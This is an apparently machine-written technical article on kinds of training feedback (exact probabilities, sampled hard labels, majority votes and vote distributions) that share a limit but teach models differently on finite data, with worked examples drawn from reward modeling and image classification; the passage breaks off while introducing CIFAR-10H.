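# Kinds of feedback that agree with unlimited data but teach models different things from limited data

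## What it means for two kinds of feedback to agree in the limit

A machine learning model learns a task from feedback on examples. For an image classifier the feedback is usually a label such as "cat", and for a language model it is often a person's judgment that one response is better than another. Whoever collects the feedback decides whether to collect one answer per example or a probability for every answer, one annotator's choice or the vote of several, and a comparison or a score. Developers also choose the formula, called a loss, that turns the feedback into a training signal.

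Two feedback schemes with the same optimum can still produce models that differ in accuracy, in confidence and in how they treat unfamiliar inputs, because no training run reaches the limit of unlimited data. Researchers often argue mathematically that such schemes lead to the same model with enough data, and use this to defend a choice between them or to dismiss the choice as unimportant. The mathematics is usually right, but how well it supports their conclusion depends on what exactly agrees in the limit and on the assumptions behind the limit.

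### Losses and optima

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates soft labels with an image of a cat that also looks somewhat like a fox. A hard label for it is "cat", while a soft label might put 0.72 on cat, 0.20 on fox, 0.06 on dog and 0.02 on rabbit. Suppose these are the true probabilities, meaning that 72% of competent annotators would answer "cat", 20% "fox" and so on. Let p be the list of true probabilities, q the list that the classifier outputs, and t the label, so that the hard label "cat" is t = (1, 0, 0, 0).

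The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy,

loss(t, q) = −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes. With a hard label only one term survives: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeled class. If the label is "cat", a classifier that put 0.72 on cat has a loss of 0.33, and one that put 0.02 there has a loss of 3.91.

The training loss is the average of this quantity over the examples in a dataset. The *population loss* is the average over the whole distribution that the inputs and labels come from, and the *population optimum* is the model that minimizes it. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, point out that the population loss depends on the true probabilities even if every label anyone collects is hard. For a given input, it averages over all possible labels, each weighted by its probability,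 and this average equals the loss on the soft label p. The loss on a dataset of hard labels is a rough estimate of that average.

Preference data work the same way with two classes. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and the label is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. A *reward model* assigns each response a number r, its reward. To get from rewards to probabilities, nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that

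P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

A reward gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 0.85 means that 70% of people prefer A. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The population optimum therefore determines the differences between those rewards but not their level. The model that writes the responses is called the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Developers either train the policy to earn high rewards from the reward model or fit it to the comparisons directly.

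Bradley-Terry is a substantive assumption about people. It implies that if 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% prefer A to C. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the assumption is not reasonable for data pooled across raters, but they use it for most of the paper.

### Only the average label counts

Cross-entropy is linear in the label: each tₖ appears multiplied by log qₖ and nowhere else. Suppose that the labels for some input vary from one labeling to the next but average out to p, which is what it means for a label to be unbiased. Then the expected loss is

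E[−Σₖ tₖ log qₖ] = −Σₖ E[tₖ] log qₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

for every possible q. How widely the labels scatter makes no difference.

Suppose the true probability of preferring response A to response B is 0.7. One collector knows this probability and records it. Another asks a random person and records 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. A third allows ties, scores them as 0.5, and gets a tie 60% of the time and a win for A the other 40%. The average label is 0.7 in each case (for the third, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), so the population loss is the same function of the model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for graded preference labels in general.

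It remains to find the q that minimizes this common loss. The standard proof, which *Dynamics to decision* (2026) sets out, splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the true probabilities. It measures how uncertain the answer is and doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. So the only minimum is at q = p.

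An unbiased label guarantees a shared optimum only with a suitable loss, such as one that is linear in the label. Under squared error, hard labels add p(1 − p) to the population loss, or 0.21 for the pair above, but the addition is the same for every model, so the optimum stays at 0.7. Under absolute error, the optima differ. The best prediction for an exact label of 0.7 is 0.7, but for sampled labels the expected error of a prediction q is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which falls until q reaches 1.

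### The noise that sampling adds

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each against the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the direction of steepest increase. A classifier typically computes a raw score sₖ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, qₖ = exp(sₖ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Substitute this into the cross-entropy and, because the entries of t add up to one, the loss becomes

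−Σₖ tₖsₖ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Its derivative with respect to sₖ is qₖ − tₖ. The gradient is simply the prediction minus the label.

Now let t be a hard label drawn from p. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the two formulas that follow:

- The mean of the gradient is q − p, because the average label is p.
- The covariance of the gradient is Diag(p) − ppᵀ, where Diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The prediction q does not vary when someone redraws the label, so all the variation comes from t.

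The mean formula implies that sampled labels move the model in the right direction on average. If the classifier gives "dog" too much probability, the average step lowers the dog score in proportion to the excess. An exact soft label produces that average step every time.

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are pₖ(1 − pₖ), the variance of a yes-or-no draw. For the cat picture they are 0.20 for cat, 0.16 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The off-diagonal entries are −pⱼpₖ. They are negative because each label goes to only one class, so a draw that pushes the cat score up pushes the fox score down. Where all annotators agree, the matrix is zero. In a trained network, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a rank correlation of 0.94 between annotators' disagreement over an image and the variance of the last-layer gradient it produced.

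The covariance does not depend on q, so the scatter around the average push q − p stays the same size as the model improves, even though the average itself shrinks toward zero. At the optimum, the expected squared length of the gradient for the cat picture is still 0.44, all of it from label sampling. With exact soft labels it is zero, and *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves that this holds for every input separately, provided the model can express the true probabilities.

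For the pair with a true probability of 0.7, one exact soft label gives that probability. A hard label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the average of ten hard labels has a standard error of √(0.21/10), or about 0.145. In about 15% of such batches, A wins five or fewer of its ten comparisons, and the estimate no longer favors A. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,100 hard labels.

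This calculation underestimates how much a model can learn from hard labels, because a model does not estimate each input in isolation. Thousands of similar pairs with one label each affect the same parameters, and their errors partly cancel. The calculation also overestimates the accuracy of soft labels, because annotators do not know that the figure is 0.7. If their soft labels average 0.9 instead, collecting more of them does not remove the error.

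### What the limit takes for granted

A limit argument requires unlimited data, exact optimization, a model class that contains the truth, and coverage of every input that matters. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze a case in which the true probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of d input features. The learner fits a model of the same form and has more than d examples. With exact soft labels, the training loss has its only minimum at the true weights, so a finite sample gives the same solution as unlimited data. If the learner instead gets hard labels sampled from the same probabilities, the minimum lies elsewhere, and more examples bring it closer to the true weights at a rate that depends on the learner's inductive bias.

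A flexible model, such as a large network, can also lower its training loss on one hard label per item by assigning a probability near 1 to every label, including the 30% or so that went against the majority. With an exact soft label of 0.7, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran an experiment that varied almost only the number of labels drawn, keeping the expected training loss the same. They used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs with a distribution of human votes for each. When they drew a new hard label for each photograph from its votes on every pass through the data, the held-out loss was 0.503. When they kept each draw for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. Training lasted 200 passes, so keeping each draw for 50 passes meant only four draws per photograph.

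**Exact optimization.** The loss of a neural network has many low regions, and gradient noise influences which one training ends up in. In the same study, networks trained on fresh hard labels ended up in much flatter regions than those trained on the full vote distributions (the largest curvature of the loss was 105 for hard labels and 242 for vote distributions). Their held-out losses were 0.505 and 0.510, a difference well within chance. Two schemes can therefore produce clearly different parameters and still predict equally well on familiar inputs.

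If two kinds of feedback both give unbiased labels and are trained with cross-entropy, their population losses are equal for every model. The best model in a class is therefore the same for both, even if the class doesn't contain the truth. For example, if people's preferences run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, no reward function can reproduce them, but hard and soft labels on the same pairs still lead to the same best-fitting reward function.

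Schemes with different losses can favor different models even with unlimited data if the model class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the losses that, like cross-entropy and squared error, are lowest at the true probabilities. These losses all agree on the best model when the truth is available, but they can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, with true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. One model gives 0.0001 for the first kind and is exact on the second. The other is exact on the first kind and gives 0.6 for the second. Cross-entropy is higher for the first model (an excess of 0.036 on the affected inputs, against 0.020) because that model treats a rare event as nearly impossible. The excess squared error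 is about a hundred times as large for the second model as for the first. If the class contained only these two models, then even with unlimited data, cross-entropy would favor the second and squared error the first.

A population loss is an average over the inputs that the training distribution produces, so what the model does on any other input doesn't affect its loss. In the theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel state, the optimum therefore equals the true probabilities only "almost surely", that is, except on inputs with total probability zero under the training distribution. To get agreement at every point of a region, *Dynamics to decision* also requires that the data have positive density throughout the region and that both functions be continuous there.

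Outside that region, how much the data constrain the predictions depends on the model class. In a logistic regression with enough varied data, the true probabilities on the training distribution determine the weights, and the weights determine the prediction everywhere else. A large neural network can fit the same probabilities and still make different predictions elsewhere. The last two assumptions therefore conflict, since a more flexible class is more likely to contain the truth but its predictions are less constrained where there are no data.

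Inductive bias, including the state of the model before training, determines what the data leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found the same difference between the two families. The experiment varied the starting point and held the feedback fixed, with finite data, so it doesn't test two feedback schemes. But it gives strong reason to doubt that agreement on a training distribution settles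 what a reward model will favor on an open question.

### Three strengths of agreement

"The same optimum" can refer to claims of quite different strength.

Two kinds of feedback can agree in the limit by teaching a model the same probabilities. Unbiased labels do this when the model is trained with cross-entropy. At the population optimum, the model predicts 0.7 where the true probability is 0.7, whichever labels it learned from, so its confidence is as trustworthy as its answers.

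Two kinds of feedback can agree in the limit on the top answer but not on how confident to be in it. Suppose a collector asks several people about the 0.7 pair and keeps only the majority verdict. The majority favors A 78% of the time with three people and 90% with nine, and a model trained on unlimited majority labels would learn those probabilities instead of 0.7. A is still the top answer, but the confidence gets further from the truth as the collector adds annotators. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work this out for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. The weights fitted to majority votes point in the right direction, which is all that classification needs, but their length grows with the square root of the number of labelers, which ruins calibration. This may be harmless for a filter that only decides yes or no, but it is more serious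 for a reward model, because the size of a reward gap affects how strongly later training favors one response over another. Nine-person majorities turn a gap of 0.85 into one of 2.2.

Two kinds of feedback can also agree on a finite sample, meaning that their losses have the same minimizer. If A wins seven of ten comparisons, a developer can train on the ten hard labels separately or on the single soft label 0.7. The first loss is −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q), where q is the model's predicted probability that A wins. This is ten times the second loss, so both have the same minimizer. Across a dataset, this requires either the same number of votes for each item or soft labels weighted by the number of votes. The result of Ghosh and colleagues shows that exact soft labels and hard labels sampled from them do not agree in this sense.

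Swamy and colleagues prove that training a policy on preferences through a reward model and training it directly agree even on finite data, in the sense that both methods have the same set of optima. This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, provided that optimization is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions. Under those conditions, label noise cannot make the two methods' optima differ, since both fit the same noise. If several models fit the comparisons equally well, the two methods can still settle on different ones.

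## Exact probabilities and hard labels sampled from them

In the simplest comparison between two kinds of feedback, one learner gets the exact probability of each label and another gets a single label sampled from those probabilities. Both see the same inputs, and with cross-entropy both have the same population optimum. Ghosh and colleagues analyze how much the sampling hurts learning in logistic regression, where the mathematics is simple enough to work out in full. The harm depends heavily on the training algorithm, even among algorithms that minimize the same loss on the same hard labels.

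### A problem with few relevant features

Each input x is a list of d numbers, or features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true probability of a positive label is σ(x·w\*), where w\* is the list of true weights and x·w\* is the sum of each feature times its weight. The list w\* is *sparse*, meaning that only s of its d weights are nonzero. The learner has n examples, with n greater than d, and no information about which features matter.

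In this example, d = 1,000, s = 10, n = 10,000, and the ten relevant weights are equal. Ghosh and colleagues set the length of w\* to 1, so each relevant weight is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The hard labels are very noisy. The true probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73 for about two-thirds of inputs, and even someone who knew the true weights would guess only about 67% of the labels correctly.

An exact soft label removes the noise completely. If the label is 0.7, then x·w\* must equal log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. A thousand independent equations determine a thousand weights, and the other 9,000 examples add nothing. Gradient descent finds the same solution. The gradient of the training loss is the average over the examples of

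(σ(x·w) − σ(x·w\*)) x,

and every term of this is zero at w = w\*. The loss is also strictly convex when the inputs span all d dimensions, so it has no other minimum. Sparsity plays no part in this argument.

With hard labels t, each either 1 or 0, the gradient at the true weights is the average of (σ(x·w\*) − t) x. Each term is zero on average but not for any particular label. Over 10,000 examples, the average for a given feature typically differs from zero by about 0.0045. Because the gradient at the true weights isn't zero, the training loss has its minimum elsewhere.

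By standard large-sample theory, the resulting error in each fitted weight is about 0.022. That is small next to a relevant weight of 0.32, but the 990 irrelevant features have errors of this size too. Together, the errors form a vector of length about 0.7, compared with 1 for w\*. The fitted weights would visibly consist of ten large values and hundreds of tiny ones. Setting the tiny ones to zero could improve the model, but ordinary gradient descent has no tendency to do this.

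### Algorithms that treat all directions alike

A learning algorithm is *rotation invariant* if its prediction stays the same when all the training inputs and the test input are rotated in the same way and the labels are unchanged. Gradient descent on the weights of a logistic regression, started from zero, has this property even if training stops early. The loss depends on the inputs only through the dot products x·w, which don't change when the inputs and weights rotate together.

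The class includes much more than logistic regression. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that it includes every neural network with a fully connected first layer, if that layer's random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction and the network is trained with plain gradient descent. The later layers can have any form, because they receive the input only through the sums that the first layer computes.

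A rotation mixes the features, so weights that are nonzero on only ten of a thousand features will typically become nonzero on all thousand. A rotation-invariant algorithm must do equally well on the sparse problem and on all its dense rotated versions, so it can't exploit the sparsity.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Normally distributed inputs of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so the algorithm has the same expected loss for w\* as for every rotated copy of w\*. This loss therefore equals its average loss on a harder problem, where the direction of the true weights is drawn uniformly at random. On that problem, no algorithm can have a lower average loss than the Bayes-optimal one, which starts with every direction equally likely and updates on the labels.

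A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 free coordinates, and n noisy labels leave a squared error of order 1/n in each. The *excess risk*, which is the population loss of the fitted model minus that of the true weights, is therefore at least of order (d − 1)/n.

With exact soft labels, the direction on the harder problem is just as random, but the equations determine it whatever it is, so rotation invariance does no harm. Warmuth and colleagues had proved a similar lower bound for linear regression with random noise added to the labels. Logistic regression doesn't need added noise, because drawing a hard label from its true probability has the same effect.

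### Weights written as products

Replacing each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ, and running gradient descent on the u's and v's instead, takes the model out of the rotation-invariant class. The predictions and the loss are the same functions of w as before. But by the chain rule, the derivative with respect to uᵢ is the derivative with respect to wᵢ multiplied by vᵢ, and the derivative with respect to vᵢ is the same derivative multiplied by uᵢ. Each weight now changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so weights that are already large grow faster than small ones.

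In the example, suppose every weight starts at 1/d = 0.001. At first, a relevant weight grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.065, give or take 0.005 for the noise in the labels. An irrelevant weight has only the noise to drive it. By the time a relevant weight has reached 90% of its true value, a typical irrelevant weight hasn't even doubled. Training has to stop at around this point, because the irrelevant weights keep growing after it and the model starts to fit the noise. (In the version that Ghosh and colleagues analyze, the products can't become negative, so they assume that the true weights are positive.)

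For this method they derive an excess risk of order s log d / n at most. In the example, leaving out constants, the two rates are

- (d − 1)/n = 999/10,000, or about 0.1, for rotation-invariant algorithms
- s log d / n = 69/10,000, or about 0.007, for gradient descent on the products.

Going by the rates alone, a rotation-invariant algorithm would need about 145,000 examples to do as well as the product method does with 10,000.

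These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts of the loss, because a model that predicts 0.5 for every input has an excess risk of only 0.094 in this problem. An algorithm with an excess risk of 0.1 would therefore be worse than one that learned nothing. Classical theory gives an excess risk of d/(2n), or 0.05 here, for the model that minimizes the training loss. Ordinary logistic regression, run to convergence, would thus miss roughly half of the possible improvement over always predicting 0.5.

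The upper bound doesn't cover the example, because the theorem requires over 400,000 data points for these values of d and s, and the bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow. There is still good reason to believe the rate. Ghosh and colleagues note that the best achievable rate for sparse logistic regression is s log(d/s)/n, up to constants, which is nearly the same.

Their experiments also fit the theory. With 50 features, five of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the product method reached a lower validation error than ordinary gradient descent. When they varied the number of features, d, and stopped each method at its best point, the excess risk of ordinary gradient descent grew roughly in proportion to d, as the lower bound implies.

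How much worse hard labels are than exact probabilities depends on the noise in the labels and on how much of that noise the learner's inductive bias filters out. But the bias has to suit the problem. If all 1,000 features mattered, s would equal d, and the product method's bound would be about seven times d/n. With sparse rewards, a similar gap can appear between policies trained through a reward model and policies trained directly on comparisons.

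### How much of this carries over to real networks

The theorem requires conditions that real tasks mostly don't meet. The relevant features have to be individual input coordinates, whereas a single pixel rarely determines what a picture shows. The inputs also have to vary equally in all directions. Ghosh and colleagues have no proof for the case where some features vary much more than others, but they tested it in an experiment. The gap between the methods persisted, though the excess risk of the ordinary method grew more slowly than d.

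With fewer examples than dimensions, even exact soft labels leave the weights undetermined. Rotation-invariant algorithms then do badly on sparse problems even without label noise. In the simplest such problem, one of d features determines the label. Warmuth and colleagues cite a known result that the error of these algorithms after k examples is still at least 1 − k/d.

Many developers use optimizers such as Adam instead of plain gradient descent. These optimizers adjust the step size for each parameter separately, so they aren't rotation invariant and the lower bound doesn't apply to them. They can still have the wrong bias, though. In the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analyzed, Adam's path curved away from sparse solutions and the model learned the noise before the signal.

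A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so its initial weights already favor some directions over others and the lower bound doesn't apply. If pretraining has made the features that matter for human preferences prominent, hard labels may be much less of a disadvantage than the theorem suggests. If it has made other features prominent, the disadvantage may be larger. The theory doesn't establish which is the case.

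Warmuth and colleagues added noisy features to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and trained a three-layer network on it. The network reached 71% accuracy with a fully connected input layer and 85% with input weights written as products. This is good evidence that the effect of the inductive bias extends to nonlinear models. The experiment doesn't measure how much worse networks learn from hard labels than from exact probabilities, since the noise was in the inputs.

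The experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh comes closer to that. Their network was convolutional, so it detected local patterns and wasn't rotation invariant in the pixels. It still did worse when trained repeatedly on the same few sampled labels, so the sampling noise hurt it even without rotation invariance.

Vote distributions only estimate the true probabilities. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained exact ones for realistic images by training a generative model for each of three classes of animal pictures. The models could produce new pictures and compute how likely each picture was under each class, which gives exact class probabilities for the generated pictures. Classifiers trained on those probabilities were up to about 1% more accurate than classifiers trained on hard labels at four of five dataset sizes between 100 and 5,000.

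This result is weaker evidence about sampling than it appears. The hard labels were the most likely classes, and random draws would have differed from them for only 0.23% of pictures, or about 12 in 5,000. Removing so little noise can't explain most of the advantage of exact probabilities. Another reason may be that a probability such as 0.9 shows that a picture is close to the boundary between classes, which a hard label can't show.

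The difference may also not show up in accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares human soft labels with single hard labels made from them. On a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H, accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with hard ones, a difference well within chance. But the model's probabilities got worse with hard labels. Its validation loss started to rise earlier in training, which is a sign of overfitting.

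### Smaller networks

Soft labels may also let a developer use a smaller network. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2025) count the neurons that a network with one hidden layer needs to classify its training data. Their soft labels are the probabilities from an infinitely wide teacher network, and their hard labels are the correct classes, not draws from those probabilities. The two kinds of label therefore give the highest probability to the same class, but the size of that probability differs.

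Let ε be the target error rate, and let γ be the margin by which the infinitely wide network can separate the classes, so that a small γ means a difficult dataset. Ignoring constants and a dependence on the number of examples, the following numbers of neurons are enough:

- 1/(γ²ε) with soft labels
- ln(1/ε)/γ⁴ with hard labels.

For a difficult dataset with a margin γ of 0.01 and a target error ε of 5%, the formulas give 200,000 neurons for soft labels and 300 million for hard ones. For an easier dataset with γ = 0.1 and a stricter target error of 0.1%, they give 100,000 for soft labels and 69,000 for hard ones. By these formulas, soft labels need fewer neurons only if γ² is smaller than ε ln(1/ε), which means γ must be below about 0.39 for a target error of 5% and below about 0.08 for a target error of 0.1%.

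The difference comes from how far the weights have to move. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the network's output grows, so training pushes the weights far from their initial values. The theorem's soft labels all lie between 0.38 and 0.62, so modest outputs are enough to match them. The proofs work by showing that the hidden layer's features stay close to their initial values, which takes more neurons if the weights move further. With γ = 0.1 and a target error of 5%, the proof for hard labels allows each neuron's weights to move about 88 times as far as the proof for soft labels does.

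Both formulas give a sufficient number of neurons, so they don't show that a network trained on hard labels needs more neurons than one trained on soft labels. They also cover only training error. Mandal and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset was greater than 4, with soft labels from a trained teacher with 512 hidden neurons. They repeated this without the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are easy to confuse.

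| Digits | Hidden neurons | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 95.77% | 96.58% |
| All | 6 | 95.33% | 96.00% |
| All | 4 | 88.84% | 95.62% |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 8 | 97.19% | 97.67% |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 6 | 96.84% | 97.26% |
| Without 1, 4, 7, 9 | 4 | 93.04% | 95.83% |

On the full dataset, networks with four neurons trained on soft labels did almost as well as networks with eight trained on hard labels. With four neurons, the advantage of soft labels was 6.8 percentage points on the full dataset and 2.8 on the easier one, which agrees with the theory. With eight neurons, it was under one point on both. Mandal and colleagues also found that soft labels helped deeper convolutional networks distinguish cats from dogs more when they added more noise to the pictures. However, a trained teacher's probabilities are not exact, and a worse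 teacher could reverse the result.

### Small samples and imperfect probabilities

In a simulation, researchers can vary the amount of data and the accuracy of the soft labels separately. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, drew points in the plane from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, and estimated the center of one class. With hard labels, they averaged the points that came from that class, and with soft labels, they averaged all the points, weighting each by its exact probability of belonging to the class.

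The soft labels gave the smaller error at every sample size from 4 to 10,000. The advantage was largest for small samples and shrank toward zero as the data grew, as expected for two methods with the same limit. It was also larger when the class was rare, because a rare class has few hard-labeled points, but with soft labels every point contributes to the estimate.

De Vries and Thierens then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and kept the hard labels correct. Training on the soft labels still worked better with very small samples, but beyond about 50 points the hard labels worked better, and this remained true as the sample grew.

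The errors in the soft labels averaged zero until de Vries and Thierens cut the labels off at 0 and 1. After that, errors could only raise the label of a point whose true probability was close to 0, so its average label became about 0.04. If the class makes up 1% of the data, these small false weights add up to more than all the correct ones and pull the estimate toward the other class. With this bias, the two kinds of feedback no longer agreed even with unlimited data.

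The same researchers ran a more realistic comparison on 17 public datasets. They fitted a model to each dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and then hid some of the features from the learners to make the correct class uncertain. This gave them soft labels with known accuracy. They could train on the full soft label, on one hard label drawn from it, or on the most probable class.

With logistic regression, the full soft labels did best and the single draws came second. The draws even beat averaged groups of models trained on the most probable class. This makes sense, because a random draw is an unbiased label, unlike the most probable class. With a support vector machine, which minimizes a different loss, the full soft labels still beat the draws on every dataset, but on average both did worse than the most probable class. Combining many such machines put the soft labels ahead again.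 All these runs used the same datasets and labels, so the ranking of the three kinds of feedback depended on the learner.

In one clinical dataset, medical experts judged whether hospital patients had a urinary tract infection and stated their confidence in each judgment. Models trained on these confidences as soft labels predicted the experts' yes-or-no verdicts about as well as models trained on the verdicts alone, and their predicted probabilities were closer to the experts' confidences. This closer match doesn't show that the probabilities were closer to the truth, because the experts' confidence was both the training signal and the standard of comparison.

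## Majority votes, individual votes and vote distributions from several annotators

Developers rarely know the exact probability of a label, but they can ask several people about each item. They can then train on the majority verdict, on every vote separately, or on the share of votes for each answer. Training on the majority verdict gives the model a different target from the other two. If all items have the same number of votes, training on separate votes and training on shares have the same minimizer, so only the course of training can make the resulting models differ.

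### How majority votes inflate confidence

Suppose five people compare responses A and B, and each independently prefers A with probability 0.7. The chances that A gets three, four or five votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority favors A about 84% of the time. With unlimited majority labels, a reward model would learn 0.84 for this pair. Other pairs shift in the same way:

| Chance that one person prefers A | Chance that a majority of five does | True reward gap | Reward gap learned from majorities |
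|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 4.75 |

Every gap roughly doubles, so a logistic model can fit majority labels well and still be far too confident. Its 0.84 is the correct probability that a panel of five would prefer A, but it overstates how likely any one person is to prefer A.

A short calculation shows why the inflation grows with the square root of the number of voters, m. If the reward gap z is small, each person prefers A with probability of about 1/2 + z/4. The expected number of votes for A then exceeds m/2 by about mz/4, with a standard deviation of about √m/2. The ratio of these two quantities is z√m/2, so the chance that A wins depends only on z√m, and quadrupling the number of voters has the same effect as doubling the reward gap.

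Cheng and colleagues (2022, revised October 2026) prove that the decision boundary still stays in place by splitting each input into its component along the true weights and the remainder. The label depends only on the first component. With normally distributed features, the remainder is independent of that component and averages zero, so majority labels don't, on average, pull the fitted weights away from the true direction. Real features may lack this independence, and a linear model fitted to majority votes can then learn a tilted boundary even from unlimited data.

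A developer who has only the majority labels can't reliably correct the model's confidence later. Cheng and colleagues show that for any length of the weights and any number of voters, some curve relating scores to votes would have produced the same labels. A developer who knows the number of voters and the true curve can correct for them, but the estimate gets less precise as the number of voters grows. With normal features, the variance of the estimated length rises with the square root of the number of voters, because a large panel's majority vote is almost certain in advance on most items.

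### How quickly each method finds the boundary

For n items with m votes each, Cheng and colleagues derive how the variance of the fitted direction depends on n and m. Leaving out constants, and again with normal features, the results are:

| | Training on every vote | Training on the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Variance if the logistic curve is correct | 1/(nm) | 1/(n√m) |
| Variance if the logistic curve is wrong | 1/n | 1/(n√m) |
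| Length of the fitted weights, relative to the true ones | 1 if the curve is correct, otherwise a constant | grows with √m |

With a correct curve and 25 votes per item, keeping every vote reduces the variance by a factor of 25, while taking the majority reduces it by a factor of about 5. The majority does worse because items whose majority verdict is nearly certain contain almost no information about the exact position of the boundary. With m votes per item, only a share of items proportional to 1/√m is close enough to the boundary for the verdict to be in doubt. The majority verdict on each of these items is about m times as informative as a single vote, because a small shift of the boundary changes the probability of the verdict much more than the probability of one person's vote. Taking the majority therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about √m.

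Using majority votes instead of individual votes loses more precision when close calls are rarer. Cheng and colleagues measure this rarity with an exponent β, where the share of items whose true probability lies within ε of one half shrinks like ε^β. With n items and m voters per item, the variance for majority votes is proportional to 1/(n·m^((2−β)/2)). Normally distributed features correspond to β = 1. If nearly all items are close calls, β is near 0 and majority votes are almost as good as individual ones. At β = 2, additional voters no longer help. Above 2, they make the estimate worse, because the majority labels follow the boundary so closely that many different boundaries separate them perfectly, and logistic regression becomes unstable.

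The second row of the table reverses the ranking. The logistic curve is wrong if, for example, annotators click at random 10% of the time, since even on the most obvious item only 95% of the votes then agree. More votes measure each item's true share more precisely, but they don't bring the assumed curve closer to that share. The mismatch shifts the weights in a different direction on each item, and only more items can average out these shifts. A majority vote avoids the problem because it turns 95% agreement into near certainty. Only the curve's shape near one half still matters, and every smooth curve is almost straight there.

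The reversal probably matters less for small panels than the table suggests. When the curve is wrong, the variance for individual votes has the form (a + b/m)/n, where a comes from the mismatch and b from chance in the votes. With one vote per item, the two methods are identical and have the same variance. If the variance for majority votes then fell exactly as 1/√m, it would drop below the variance for individual votes at m = (b/a)². If a were one-tenth of b, this would take 100 votes per item, and few datasets have close to that many. The estimate is rough because the rates describe large m.

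A developer can also estimate the curve from the data, or estimate each annotator's reliability, and then refit the model to all the votes. Cheng and colleagues prove that this restores the 1/(nm) rate if the estimates converge to the truth. Their model assumes that all annotators share one set of true weights and differ only in how noisily they apply them, so it doesn't cover annotators who want different things.

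Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on two small sets of real votes and one large artificial set. The first set had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph. They fitted logistic regressions to features from a pretrained network, using between 1 and 35 votes per photograph. Classification improved with more votes under both methods, but training on every vote gave clearly lower classification and calibration errors. The methods differed little on the whole of CIFAR-10H, because more than 80% of the images had a unanimous label. On the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, training on every vote was again better. These votes surely didn't follow a logistic curve exactly, yet the predicted reversal didn't appear with up to 45 voters.

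In the artificial dataset, a neural network whose accuracy the researchers could adjust labeled 60,000 photographs. Training on every vote beat majority voting and two established algorithms that estimate the annotators' reliability. This is weaker evidence, because the labels came from the same kind of model that the learner fitted, so the researchers had built in the condition under which training on every vote should work best. More interestingly, both algorithms worked better when the learner trained on their estimated probabilities instead of on the most likely labels.

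### Vote distributions in neural networks

CIFAR-10H comes from Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 people to sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten categories and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They then trained eight kinds of convolutional network on the vote distributions and, for comparison, on CIFAR-10's original labels.

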